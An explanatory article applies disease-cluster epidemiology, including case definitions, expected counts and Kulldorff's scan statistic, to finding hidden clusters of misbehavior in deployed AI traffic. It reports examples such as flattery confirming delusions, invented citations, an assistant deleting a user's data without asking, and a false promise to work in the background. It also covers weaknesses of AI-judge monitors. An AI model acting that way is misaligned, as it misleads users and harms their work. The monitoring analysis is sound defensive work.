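# Detecting unlabeled clusters of misbehavior in deployed AI systems

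## Misbehavior clusters and the missing group labels

A misbehavior cluster is a set of inputs or users for which a deployed AI model behaves badly more often than expected. The bad behavior may be flattery that confirms a delusion, an invented legal citation, or an agent (a model that acts through software tools) deleting files nobody asked it to touch. The company running the model can usually estimate how often the model misbehaves overall. It is harder to find a kind of request or user for which the rate is several times higher, especially if nobody recorded that kind as a category.

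Epidemiologists have worked on a similar problem for decades. Health departments look for places where a disease is more common than expected, often without knowing beforehand where those places are, how large they are or what causes the disease. Some researchers now apply these methods to AI. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses disease-surveillance models on AI incident data, with a measure of exposure as the denominator, to distinguish surges in harm from a stable background level. A company monitoring its own model can count individual conversations or agent actions, which are smaller units than incidents.

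### Cases, expected counts and clusters

A case is one conversation or agent action that counts as bad behavior by the model. A written rule, the case definition, sets out what counts. According to *Outbreak and Case Definitions*, a guide from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, such a rule sets criteria for person, place, time and clinical features. One of its examples covers any student at a certain high school whose fever and cough began between January 4 and 24, 2023. A rule for AI traffic similarly needs to specify the users and product, the week, and exactly what the model did. Another model, an AI judge, usually applies the rule, and it also makes errors.

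A number of cases means little without the population at risk, which is all the conversations, actions or users in which a case could have occurred. *Disease Clusters*, a training text from the US Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry (ATSDR), gives the example of four teachers with breast cancer at one elementary school. Whether four is a lot depends on the expected count, which is the number of cases a group would have if nothing were unusual there. The simplest way to calculate it is to multiply the size of the group by the overall rate, so 400 conversations at an overall rate of 1% give an expected count of 4.

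The simple version misleads when groups differ in ways that affect the expected count. Older people get more cancer, so a county with many pensioners will have more cases than the state average even if nothing is wrong. In *Guidelines for Examining Unusual Patterns of Cancer and Environmental Concerns*, the CDC's current guidance for health departments, Foster, Lavery and colleagues (2026) therefore calculate the expected count separately for each age group. Their example is a made-up county, and the last column's ratios for single age groups are calculated from their figures.

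| Age group | Population | State rate | Expected cases | Observed cases | Observed / expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–49 | 20,000 | 0.001 | 20 | 50 | 2.50 |
| 50–59 | 23,000 | 0.007 | 161 | 150 | 0.93 |
| 60–69 | 25,000 | 0.010 | 250 | 200 | 0.80 |
| 70+ | 15,000 | 0.015 | 225 | 250 | 1.11 |
| Total | 83,000 | | 656 | 650 | 0.99 |

Foster and colleagues use the table to show how a county gets a value of 0.99, which means no overall excess. But the same table shows two and a half times the expected number of cases among people in their forties. This excess doesn't appear in the total because people in their fifties and sixties have fewer cases than expected, which cancels it out.

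A region is any set of inputs or users that a method tests as a candidate cluster. In epidemiology, it is usually a geographic area. In AI traffic, it could be all conversations in Portuguese or a few hundred similarly worded requests.

In 1990, the CDC defined a cluster as an unusual aggregation of health events, "real or perceived", reported to a health agency. Goodman, LaKind and colleagues (2014), in *Cancer Cluster Investigations*, describe the agency's later shift to a statistical excess that exists whether or not anyone perceives it. The current definition, from Foster and colleagues, is "a greater than expected number" of cases of the same cancer, or of cancers with related causes, within a group of people, in a geographic area, over a defined period. Foster and colleagues warn that changing the area can accidentally create or obscure a cluster. The choice of period also matters because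 it affects both the observed and the expected count.

Even the CDC uses "cluster" loosely. In its *Epidemiology Glossary*, the number of cases in a cluster may or may not exceed the expected number, which is often unknown. For AI traffic, it is more useful to define a cluster strictly, as a region whose true rate of cases is higher than expected. Nobody observes the true rate directly, and the observed rate varies by chance, so a region can show an excess without being a cluster, and a real cluster can go a week without showing one.

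### What averages and known groups miss

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, for the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common of the severe forms, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those on software development, a difference that a single rate for the whole service would hide.

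The usual remedy is to split the results by group label, meaning a recorded attribute such as language, age or topic. This works well where the label exists. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) gave a language model 160 questions about linked tables, and it got 58 (36%) wrong. They had labeled the questions by the number of lookups needed to get from a project to its code. The error rate was 65% on questions that needed three lookups and 7.5% on those that needed one.

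Even when they have labels, evaluators tend to look at one attribute at a time. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), which deals with language models used in place of survey respondents, recommends also reporting results for combinations of two or three attributes, because aggregate checks fail at these intersections. It also recommends defining the subgroups before looking at the data, based on the decision at stake. This is a sound way for evaluators to avoid fooling themselves, but it limits the search to groups that somebody could think of.

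Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BehaviorBox*, note that splitting data by group requires knowing the relevant groups ahead of time and having metadata that records who or what belongs to them. Both are often missing. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues, 2021) instead searched without group labels for inputs that a model represents in similar ways and on which it does badly. The search found that a model for sorting Amazon reviews into positive and negative, trained only on English sentences, consistently classified Spanish reviews as negative. In a model that guesses gender from photographs, one of the weak spots was faces seen from the side. The photographs had labels for perceived age, race and gender but not for camera angle, so no split by the available labels could have isolated the side views.

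*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a medical image classifier with high overall accuracy can consistently miss a rare but aggressive subtype of cancer, a pattern known as hidden stratification. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models also make systematic errors on specific subsets of data, and that these "error slices" are hard to identify.

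Sometimes a fault that nobody knows about yet creates the group. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code, its programming agent, so that a session left idle for over an hour would drop the model's old reasoning once. Because of a bug, the session kept dropping it at every later turn, and the agent became forgetful and repetitive. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, this was hard to see because two other changes were hurting other parts of the traffic on other dates, and together the three looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation". At first, neither internal use nor the company's evaluations reproduced the problems. Users' reports led Anthropic to them, and it took over a week to find and confirm the cause of the idle-session bug. This is better described as poor quality than as misbehavior, but a cluster of misbehavior could hide in the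 same way. The length of a pause is easy to measure, but before the bug there was little reason to split quality figures by it.

### Three ways to arrive at a region

How much an excess of cases proves depends on how the investigator came to look at that region. Investigators need to distinguish three situations.

The simplest method tests a group named in advance. Epidemiologists run what Foster and colleagues call focused tests around a known source of pollution, whose location they must fix before the assessment. An AI company does the same when it releases a new feature and checks whether cases are more common in the conversations that use it. Such a test involves only one region and one comparison, but the expected count can still mislead. *Spatial Epidemiology* points out that these tests usually assume a flat background risk. Where risk has peaks and troughs everywhere, an excess at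 one point may be nothing unusual. The background in AI traffic is far from flat, judging by the gap between relationship advice and software development.

Some clusters are investigated because somebody reports them. State health departments in the United States hear of more than 1,000 suspected cancer clusters a year, and investigations have rarely found a common cause. *Bayesian versus frequentist statistical inference for investigating a one-off cancer cluster* separates two questions that the public tends to ask together: whether the cases share a cause, and, if no cause is found, whether chance can explain their number. The second is hard to answer because the people who report a cluster have already chosen the boundary of the region. Goodman and colleagues explain that people tend to draw it around the social or neighborhood network in which they know of cases. This may create an apparent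 cluster by leaving out exposed people who stayed healthy, or hide a real one by leaving out relevant cases. In the CDC's 2013 guidelines, *Investigating Suspected Cancer Clusters and Responding to Community Concerns*, Abrams, Anderson and colleagues therefore tell agencies to avoid defining the case, the population, the area or the exposure period after the fact.

In an open search, the investigator has no prior suspicion and checks all the data for any region that stands out. About half of the health agencies that answered a CDC survey routinely analyze their cancer data this way, and Foster and colleagues encourage the others to do so. The case for open search is stronger for AI systems because users may not complain. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. A company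 that waits for reports may therefore hear little about a model that tells people what they want to hear, even though it will hear about forgetful coding agents.

### The Texas sharpshooter

Open search is prone to the Texas sharpshooter fallacy, named after a Texan who fires at the side of a barn, paints a target around the tightest group of bullet holes and claims to be a marksman. The holes really are close together, but it is a mistake to judge them as if the target had been there before the shots. The logician John Venn told a version of the story in 1866, with a door and a piece of chalk.

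People commit the Texas sharpshooter fallacy with disease when they notice several cases on one street, draw a boundary around that street, and then find the rate inside it surprising. According to ATSDR, some schools, church groups and neighborhoods in a large population will almost inevitably have clusters of chronic disease, in the loose sense of "cluster". Even when such a cluster arises by chance, it looks to the people living there like a pattern with a cause.

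The fallacy also undermines the p-value, the most common measure of surprise. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed by chance alone, if nothing unusual were going on. Repantis and colleagues compute one by randomly reassigning a label such as "needs three lookups" among the questions and counting how often the shuffled groups differ in error rate by at least as much as the real ones did. Many researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is 0.05 or less. This threshold is reasonable for one group named in advance. But Foster and colleagues remind health departments that when they make many comparisons, they should expect about 5% to pass by chance alone. Reporting only the most striking of these comparisons commits the same fallacy.

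Selection also tends to exaggerate the size of an effect. Repantis and colleagues chose their patterns on one half of the questions and measured them again on the other half. For the three-lookup questions, a pattern they had built into the test, the gap in error rates was 67 percentage points in the first half and 48 in the second, so even a real effect looked larger in the data used to select it. For one of the other patterns, however, the gap grew from 27 points to 42. On two public benchmarks, none of the patterns they tested passed their checks. But with so few questions, the procedure would rarely have confirmed a true difference of 5 to 15 points, so this result is only weak evidence that no such differences exist.

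Caution therefore has a drawback, which three further terms help to describe. Sensitivity is the share of real clusters for which a method raises an alarm. Specificity is the share of ordinary regions for which it raises no alarm. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that correspond to real clusters, and it matters most to whoever has to follow up the alarms. It can be low even when the other two are high. Suppose 10 regions out of 1,000 are real clusters, and a method has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% each. It finds 9 of the 10 clusters but also raises an alarm for 99 of the 990 ordinary regions, so only about 8% of its 108 alarms are real.

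### Twelve cases where four were expected

Suppose a company examines 100,000 conversations from one week, and its AI judge marks 1,000 of them (1%) as cases. Software then defines 5,000 candidate regions, which may overlap and have no group labels. One region contains 400 conversations, and 12 of them are cases. At the overall rate, it would have 4.

The weekly average does not reveal the cluster. Without the 8 extra cases, the overall rate would have been 0.992% instead of 1%, and chance alone easily moves the weekly total by 30 cases in either direction. No user has complained, either.

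The company noticed this region of 400 conversations because it stood out among 5,000 regions. If an employee had named it beforehand as a likely trouble spot, 12 cases against an expected 4 would be a single comparison and fairly strong evidence. As it is, the region may be a real cluster, with a rate three times the normal one and a cause that an engineer could find and fix, or it may have stood out by chance. To tell which, the company has to know how far the most extreme of 5,000 regions would exceed its expected count in a week when no region had a raised rate.

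## Deciding what counts as a case and counting the exposed

The 12 cases in the 400-conversation region are conversations that an AI judge flagged. Some of the flags may be wrong, and several may come from the same user. The expected count of 4 also assumes that these requests were no harder for the model than the rest of its work. Wrong flags, repeat users or harder requests could each explain the excess without a cluster or chance variation.

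New York City's health department searches for clusters among all reports of a disease, because waiting for confirmation would take time. *Prospective Spatiotemporal Cluster Detection Using SaTScan* (Levin-Rector, Kulldorff and colleagues, 2024) calls these reports "events" and uses "cases" only for those that meet the official definition. The department normally investigates a cluster only if it includes at least three events that nobody has ruled out. An AI company can treat its judge's flags in the same way, as quick but provisional reports of true cases.

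### Writing the case definition

A broad case definition brings in more cases but can mix unrelated faults. According to Goodman and colleagues, most reports of cancer clusters combine cancers of different organs with no known common cause, so looking for a single cause tends to mislead or find nothing. A definition that covers all bad behavior by an AI model would similarly mix flattery with invented citations. Under this definition, two extra invented citations in the region of 400 would hardly stand out against an expected count of 4. They would stand out if the definition covered only invented citations and the expected count were 0.1. But a company would need many such narrow definitions, and it can't write one for a fault nobody has imagined.

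Faults outside the definition of a case can go uncounted, as Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) found in *Catching One in Five*, a study of an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In 100 test conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects, while the automatic check flagged none. The AI judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalization. Half of the 30 recurring problems that people found, such as items appearing in the cart unasked, had no matching category. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote 114 notes about faulty order confirmations or carts, but filed 113 of them under brand voice. The check that could block a release reacted only to crashes and failed fixed tests, so the failure was partly that the judge's scores weren't connected to it. But it also suggests that a company should keep and search its judge's free-text notes as well as the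 scores.

### Complaints, AI judges and indirect signs

Complaints are the easiest cases to collect, but they cover only what users notice, mind and bother to report. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) measured the share of all Pinterest views that went to content breaking a given rule, and found that it correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. They attribute gaps in the reports partly to some people not reporting content they were looking for. Similarly, some users who enjoy a model's flattery won't report it.

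A company can avoid this selection by having an AI judge read a random sample of all traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used GPT-5 to look for 20 categories of misbehavior in ChatGPT traffic, and analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four model releases. The sample must be large to find clusters. If the judge read only one conversation in a hundred, it would see about 4 of the 400 in the region, and probably none of the 12 it would flag.

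Pinterest gets more from its labeling budget by sampling more heavily from content to which its existing safety models give high risk scores, then reweighting the results to correct for the oversampling. This raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. The method would probably help less with unknown misbehavior, because a safety model won't necessarily give it a high risk score.

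Companies can also look for indirect signs, such as a user who becomes more upset as a conversation goes on. Epidemiologists similarly use syndromic surveillance to count symptoms before anyone has made a diagnosis, for example by tracking emergency-room visits for fever and cough. This gives them earlier warning and may reveal a disease nobody is testing for, although fever has many causes.

### OpenAI's study of worsening moods

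Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, tried this at OpenAI on past ChatGPT conversations whose users let the company use their data to improve its models. AI judges looked for conversations in which the user's mood worsened, then considered whether ChatGPT had done anything wrong that might have caused it. The judges had no list of faults to look for. They explained each problem and quoted evidence from the conversation, and AI models then grouped the problems by theme.

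Conversations with a worsening mood were roughly twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. In one, a user asked in ambiguous terms for an Excel macro to delete certain data. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows, without asking first or making a backup, and the user reported losing everything. In another, ChatGPT promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours. The judges also found some faults that users did not seem to notice.

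Some findings were harder to classify. One user, apparently in distress, asked ChatGPT to polish a message begging another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. If the user meant to mislead someone, Sheahan treats this as human misuse rather than model misbehavior. A case definition has to settle in advance whether such misuse counts, or a search will return clusters of scammers along with clusters of model faults.

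As a check, Sheahan compared the judges' findings for GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The findings matched differences already known from release notes and social media, such as GPT-5's less colloquial tone. The method can therefore detect broad differences between models, which are much easier to see than a problem in a few hundred conversations.

Sheahan also compared the judges on a mixture of real conversations and ones from red-teaming, in which people try to provoke failures. One measure was how closely their severity ratings, from 0 to 7, matched those of human experts. The other was F1, a score that combines the share of real problems found with the share of flags that are right. On both, GPT-5 did better than OpenAI's older model o3, and o3 did better than o1. But problems were more common in the test set than in real traffic. Wrong flags make up a larger share of all flags when problems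 are rare, so we can't tell from these scores what share would be wrong in everyday use. Sheahan gives no overall rate of violations and no false-alarm rate for real traffic.

Even if a worsening mood doubles the risk of a violation, it is a good reason to read a conversation but a poor case definition. Suppose that 5% of conversations show a worsening mood, and that 2% of these contain a violation, against 1% of the rest. Then 98% of the conversations with a worsening mood contain no violation, and the other 2% account for only about a tenth of all violations. Defining cases by mood would also produce false clusters around subjects such as grief, where people may get upset whatever the model does.

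### How judge errors create false clusters

An AI judge also has a sensitivity and a specificity, measured on single conversations instead of regions. Suppose the judge in the running example flags 90% of true cases (its sensitivity) and 0.5% of harmless conversations (a specificity of 99.5%). If it flags 1% of the week's conversations, the true rate of cases is only about 0.56%. The table shows where the flags come from, and what happens if specificity falls to 97.5% in the region of 400 while the true rate there stays the same.

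| | All 100,000 conversations | Region of 400, specificity 99.5% | Region of 400, specificity 97.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 559 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| True cases flagged | 503 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 497 | 2.0 | 9.9 |
| Total flags | 1,000 | 4.0 | 12.0 |

About half of the 1,000 flags are wrong, even though the judge flags only one harmless conversation in 200. If these errors are spread evenly, they make real clusters harder to detect but don't create false ones. But if specificity falls by two percentage points in one region alone, that is enough to produce all 12 flags with no excess of true cases. Specificity might fall this way on dark fiction or medical slang, and Clio, Anthropic's system for grouping conversations by topic, has revealed clusters of wrongly flagged conversations.

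The problem grows as the behavior gets rarer. Dobi and colleagues calculate that when 0.1% of content breaks a rule, wrongly flagging 0.1% of the harmless content makes about half of all flags wrong. Many kinds of AI misbehavior are rarer still. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues measured 3.7 cases of disallowed self-harm content per 100,000 assistant turns (single replies by the model), compared with 322.3 fabricated facts. A judge with a specificity of 99.99% would wrongly flag about 10 turns in every 100,000, so the self-harm judge must have had a higher specificity, but we cannot tell from the rate alone how many of the 3.7 cases were real.

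There is good evidence that the accuracy of AI judges varies between regions. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by government AI institutes in ten languages. The AI judge and human annotators disagreed on 18.9% of labels in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on 5% or less in four others. Most languages had few annotators, so some of the disagreement may be human error. The judge and annotators most often disagreed when a response began with a warning but then gave harmful content, which the judge often accepted. Misses like these reduce the number of flags and can hide a real cluster.

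LLM judges produce both false negatives and false positives. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, checked 400 GPT-4o judgments and found 33 unsafe responses marked safe and 15 harmless ones marked unsafe. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that six judges were inconsistent even when rating translations or paraphrases of the same response.

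Companies could easily overlook such differences. In several studies covered by *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), researchers checked the judge only in English or pooled results across languages into one figure.

### Correcting a rate for judge error

If sensitivity and specificity are known, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests recovers the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI judges. The flag rate consists of the true cases that the judge catches plus the harmless conversations that it wrongly flags:

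flag rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.01 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.005 / 0.895, or about 0.56%.

In practice, the company has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from conversations that people have also labeled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in these estimates. When cases are rare, most of the uncertainty in the true rate comes from them. By the paper's variance formula, checking the judge on 1,000 harmless conversations would give an interval of about 0.1% to 1% for the true rate in the example. Checking it on 10,000 would narrow the interval to roughly 0.4% to 0.7%. Reading more traffic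 with the AI judge would hardly narrow it.

The correction also fails when there are few flags. It gives a negative rate for a region with one flag in 400 conversations. Zhang and colleagues point out that no correction can recover the true rate for the coffee-ordering agent, whose automatic check flagged nothing.

For cluster detection, the greatest danger is applying one company-wide correction to every region. In the region where specificity has fallen to 97.5%, the flag rate is 3%, three times the average. If the company corrects both rates with the usual specificity of 99.5%, the region's rate becomes 2.8% against 0.56% overall, so the false cluster appears to have five times the average rate instead of three. With the region's own specificity, the formula gives about 0.57%, and the excess disappears.

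Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of failure in real data, though in comparisons between models rather than regions. Fiedler rates a judge by the formula's denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. One judge scored 0.64 on a model's math answers but only 0.18 on the same model's biology answers. In biology, that model was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than a rival. The judge's raw labels made it look 11.5 points less accurate, and applying a shared correction to both models made it look 21.8 points less accurate.

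Correcting each model separately with the same formula gave an interval from 64 points behind to 35 ahead, which is too wide to be useful. A method called PPI++ starts from the average of the human labels for each model and uses the AI judge only to adjust it. It did better, getting the direction right, but it put the lead at 13.7 points, nearly three times the true figure.

No company can label enough conversations to measure its judge's specificity separately in thousands of regions, but it can have people read the flagged conversations in the few regions that stand out. If the judge is working as usual in the region of 400 conversations, about 10 of the 12 flags should be real, because the true rate must then be far above average. If specificity has fallen to 97.5%, only about 2 should be real. Reading the 12 conversations is usually enough to tell which has happened. Similarly, Dobi and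 colleagues at Pinterest treat a sudden rise as suspect until the AI has labeled the same content again and experts have checked the items that contributed most to it.

### Choosing the unit to count

One person can produce many cases. If 9 of the 12 flagged conversations come from one user retrying the same request, counting that user once leaves four cases in the region, which is about what the company expected. For diseases that spread within families, such as norovirus and shigellosis, New York City's health department keeps only one event per household, so that one sick family does not look like a community outbreak. An AI company can likewise count one case per user per week, or one per customer if a single business sends thousands of automated requests.

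If each case is an affected user, the population at risk must also be counted in users, and heavy users have more chances to become a case. At a rate of 1% per conversation, a person with 200 conversations has an 87% chance of at least one case, while a person with two has a 2% chance. A region full of heavy users will have an above-average share of affected users even if the model misbehaves at the same rate per conversation there as elsewhere. To correct for this, the company has to calculate each user's chance of being affected from their number of conversations, then add up these chances to get the expected number of cases.

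Pinterest's main measure counts views, so a violating post that a million people see counts more than one that nobody opens. Dobi and colleagues also describe "user reach", the share of daily users who saw at least one violating item. For AI traffic, counting conversations shows how often the model fails, while counting users shows how many people are affected. A fault that hits one user 50 times looks large by the first measure and small by the second, so it makes sense to calculate both for any region that stands out.

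The choice between turns and whole conversations affects which faults the judge can see. Williams and colleagues had their judges label only the final assistant turn of each conversation. In one of Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT ended eight turns in a row by asking permission to continue. No single turn looks wrong, so a judge has to assess the whole conversation. But longer conversations give the model more opportunities to fail, so a company that counts conversations should adjust the expected count for their length.

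### Counting the exposed

Complaints usually arrive without a count of the people who could have complained. Thirty complaints from Portuguese speakers and ten from Danish speakers may only reflect how many conversations took place in each language. Dividing by the number of conversations solves only part of the problem, because some groups of users may complain more readily than others. Levin-Rector and colleagues warn of a similar problem in New York, where increased testing for a disease in one neighborhood can look like an outbreak there.

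The traffic count must also cover the same conversations as the cases. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, temporary chats, programming agents and any conversation with an attached file, among others. Their rates describe the remaining traffic well but would not reveal a cluster among people who upload contracts. A company that divided the number of cases from all its products by this filtered traffic count would find false clusters wherever the filter had removed most conversations.

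Some subjects are harder for a model wherever they come up, and the expected count should reflect this, just as cancer guidelines adjust for age. Suppose that, across all traffic, the judge flags 5% of conversations that ask for legal citations and 0.5% of conversations on other subjects. If the 400 conversations are split evenly between the two groups, the expected count is 200 × 0.05 + 200 × 0.005 = 11, so 12 flags are unremarkable.

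This kind of adjustment can also hide the misbehavior the company is looking for. If the model has just become worse at legal citations everywhere, the 5% already includes the new fault, and no region of legal questions will stand out. New York City does not adjust for patients' characteristics in its routine searches because doing so could similarly hide an outbreak in one demographic group. A company can reduce the problem by calculating each subject's rate from earlier weeks.

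New York City bases the expected count on each area's past share of the city's cases. If five census tracts had 2.3% of the cases in the preceding period, and the whole city has 100 cases now, the expected count for those tracts is 2.3. A version of the scan statistic built on this idea needs no population data. In AI traffic, comparing each region with its own past also largely cancels out the judge's long-standing errors. If the judge has always been bad at Telugu, its wrong flags are in the baseline too. But a region where the model has always behaved badly never stands out. To find old faults as well as new ones, a company has to compare each region both with its own past and with similar traffic elsewhere.

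Comparisons with the past work only if the measurement stays the same. When laboratories adopt a new type of test and find more infections, Levin-Rector and colleagues shorten the baseline to begin after the change. A company that replaces its AI judge can avoid shortening the baseline by running the new judge on stored conversations from earlier weeks. The model's behavior also drifts. Williams and colleagues found that misbehavior rates typically varied more from week to week within a release than between consecutive releases, possibly because OpenAI also changed system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model. An expected count from three months ago may therefore be wrong even if the company has not released a new model.

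## The scan statistic

A scan statistic is the highest score a search finds among its candidate regions. The score means little until a researcher knows how high a score the same search would find in data without clusters. The company in the running example needs this comparison to judge its region of 400 conversations.

### Naus's moving window

In the 1960s, the statistician Joseph Naus worked on a one-dimensional version of the problem. Suppose events happen at random times during a year, and a seven-day window slides along the year. The scan statistic is the largest number of events the window ever contains. Naus wanted to know the probability that this number would reach a given size if an event were equally likely at every moment.

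The probability is hard to calculate because the windows overlap. A window that starts on Monday shares six of its seven days with the window that starts on Tuesday, so their counts are far from independent. Naus also studied a rectangle moving over a square and found upper and lower bounds for the probability (Costa and Kulldorff, 2009, *Applications of Spatial Scan Statistics*).

Wallenstein and Naus point out in *Scan Statistics for Temporal Surveillance for Biologic Terrorism* that a seven-day cluster may fall across two calendar weeks, so that neither week contains all of it. Testing each calendar week is simpler than scanning, but it can split a cluster in this way, and so can testing fixed categories of AI traffic.

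Wallenstein and Naus applied a moving window to US reports of brucellosis, a bacterial infection. In three consecutive weeks of 2002 there were 19 cases, against an expected 5.18. They calculated a probability of about 0.0004 that chance would produce such an excess in at least one three-week window during a year. Fourteen or 15 cases would have been enough for a p-value below 0.05. The original scan statistic assumes a constant rate, but brucellosis reports vary with the season, so Wallenstein and Naus compared each window with its own expected count.

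### How Kulldorff scores a region

In 1997, the biostatistician Martin Kulldorff published a version of the scan statistic for maps that lets both the population at risk and the size of the window vary from place to place. According to the National Cancer Institute's *SaTScan* page, Kulldorff wrote the first two versions of the SaTScan software while working there. US health agencies still use the software. For example, ATSDR's *SatScan Tutorials* (2026) show beginners how to analyze prostate cancer in Pennsylvania census tracts.

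The method starts with a list of candidate regions, usually circles. The software centers a circle on each area of the map and widens it one neighboring area at a time, often until it covers half of the population. This produces many overlapping circles of different sizes. In AI traffic, a company with a good measure of the distance between conversations could build candidate regions by starting from each conversation and repeatedly adding the most similar ones.

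The overlap makes the calculation harder, but it helps detection. Neill (2009), in *Expectation-based scan statistics for monitoring spatial time series data*, added simulated outbreaks to real emergency-room data from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. With one false alarm allowed per month, a scan over all rectangles on a fine grid took 2.22 days on average to detect an outbreak. Testing the cells of a fixed grid separately took 2.62 days with the best cell size and 3.29 days with the finest. A small outbreak is harder to detect when its cases are pooled with normal counts in a large cell, as is a large outbreak when its cases are split among many small cells.

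Kulldorff's method scores each candidate region by comparing two explanations of the data: the rate is the same everywhere, apart from known differences in the expected counts, or it is higher inside the region than outside. Let C be the total number of cases, c the number inside the region, and E the expected count there, with all expected counts scaled to add up to C.

If there is no cluster, each case has a probability of E/C of falling inside the region. If there is one, the best estimate of that probability is c/C. A cluster therefore makes each case inside the region c/E times as probable, and each case outside (C − c)/(C − E) times as probable. Multiplying these ratios over all the cases and taking the natural logarithm (ln) gives the score:

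score = c ln(c/E) + (C − c) ln((C − c)/(C − E))

A region with no more cases than expected gets a score of zero. The region in the running example has 12 cases against an expected 4, out of 1,000 in total, so its score is:

12 ln(12/4) + 988 ln(988/996) = 13.18 − 7.97 = 5.2

The score can be used to compare regions of very different sizes, unlike the ratio of observed to expected cases. The other two regions in this table are hypothetical, with the same overall rate of 1%.

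| Conversations in region | Expected cases | Observed cases | Observed / expected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 1 | 50 | 2.9 |
| 400 | 4 | 12 | 3 | 5.2 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 130 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Thirty more cases than expected among 10,000 conversations are stronger evidence of a cluster than a single case in a region of two conversations, even though the ratio of observed to expected cases is much smaller.

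### Why ranking the highest score accounts for the search

The score is a logarithm, so 5.2 means the data are about 184 times as probable with a cluster in this region as without one. This ratio overstates the evidence for a cluster, because the formula used the rate that best fitted the region and the company picked the region out of 5,000.

A Monte Carlo test shows what such a search finds by chance. A computer simulates 999 weeks with no real clusters. For each week, it scatters 1,000 cases at random over the 100,000 conversations, giving each conversation a chance in proportion to its expected count. It then scores the same 5,000 regions and keeps only the highest score. Finally, it ranks the real week's highest score among all 1,000. If the real score comes 30th, the p-value is 30/1,000, or 0.03.

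The ranking needs no further correction for the number of regions, because the search has the same 5,000 chances to find something by luck in every simulated week. If the real week has no cluster either, its highest score comes from the same distribution as the simulated ones, so it has a 5% chance of ranking in the top 50 of the 1,000, regardless of how many regions there are or how much they overlap. A p-value calculated for the highest-scoring region alone doesn't account for the search across all the others.

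As a rough calculation, suppose each of the 5,000 regions contains 400 conversations. The probability that a given region reaches 12 cases by chance is about 0.0009, so an average week without clusters would have between four and five such regions. Because the regions overlap, these would tend to occur together, with none in some weeks and many in others. But if 250 of the regions cover the whole week's traffic without overlapping, the chance that at least one of them reaches 12 is about 20%, and including the other 4,750 regions can only increase this chance. The p-value would therefore be at least about 0.2, and the region with a score of 5.2 would be weak evidence of a cluster.

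The simulation must repeat every step of the real search. If the company's software draws its regions around the flagged conversations, it must draw new regions around the simulated cases in each run. Otherwise the real week will tend to look more unusual than it is, because only its regions were fitted to its own cases. The ranking also accounts for only one scan, so a company that scans every day must also correct for the number of days.

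With 999 simulations, the p-value can't be lower than 0.001. *Data-driven inference for the spatial scan statistic* (Almeida, Duarte and colleagues, 2011) cites a shortcut that fits the Gumbel distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the simulated maxima. With this curve, 100 simulations are about as accurate as 10,000 without it.

Almeida and colleagues also found that the test's false-alarm rate depends on the size of the highest-scoring region. They ran a million simulations without clusters on each of two maps, one of homicides around Belo Horizonte in Brazil and one of deaths in the northeastern United States. The highest-scoring region was usually very small, so small regions largely determined the 5% threshold. The score passed this threshold only about 3% to 4% of the time when the region was small, but more than 5% of the time when it was large. The overall false-alarm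 rate is still correct, but a large region with a p-value just under 0.05 deserves some extra suspicion.

### Adding time to the search

If a fault began on Tuesday, it is easier to find in the data since Tuesday than in the total for the month. A space-time scan therefore combines every candidate region with several candidate periods. On a map, each combination forms a cylinder whose base is a circle and whose height is the number of days. For monitoring, the scan considers only periods that run up to the present. In AI traffic, one candidate could be all requests from the last three days that are similar to a given request.

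The best length for the period scanned depends on how fast the problem grows. Neill simulated outbreaks that grew slowly over 28 days and allowed one false alarm per year. A scan of the latest day alone took 23.4 days on average to detect them, while a scan that considered periods of up to a week took 8.5. With faster outbreaks and one false alarm per month, the one-day scan was slightly quicker, at 2.3 days against about 2.5.

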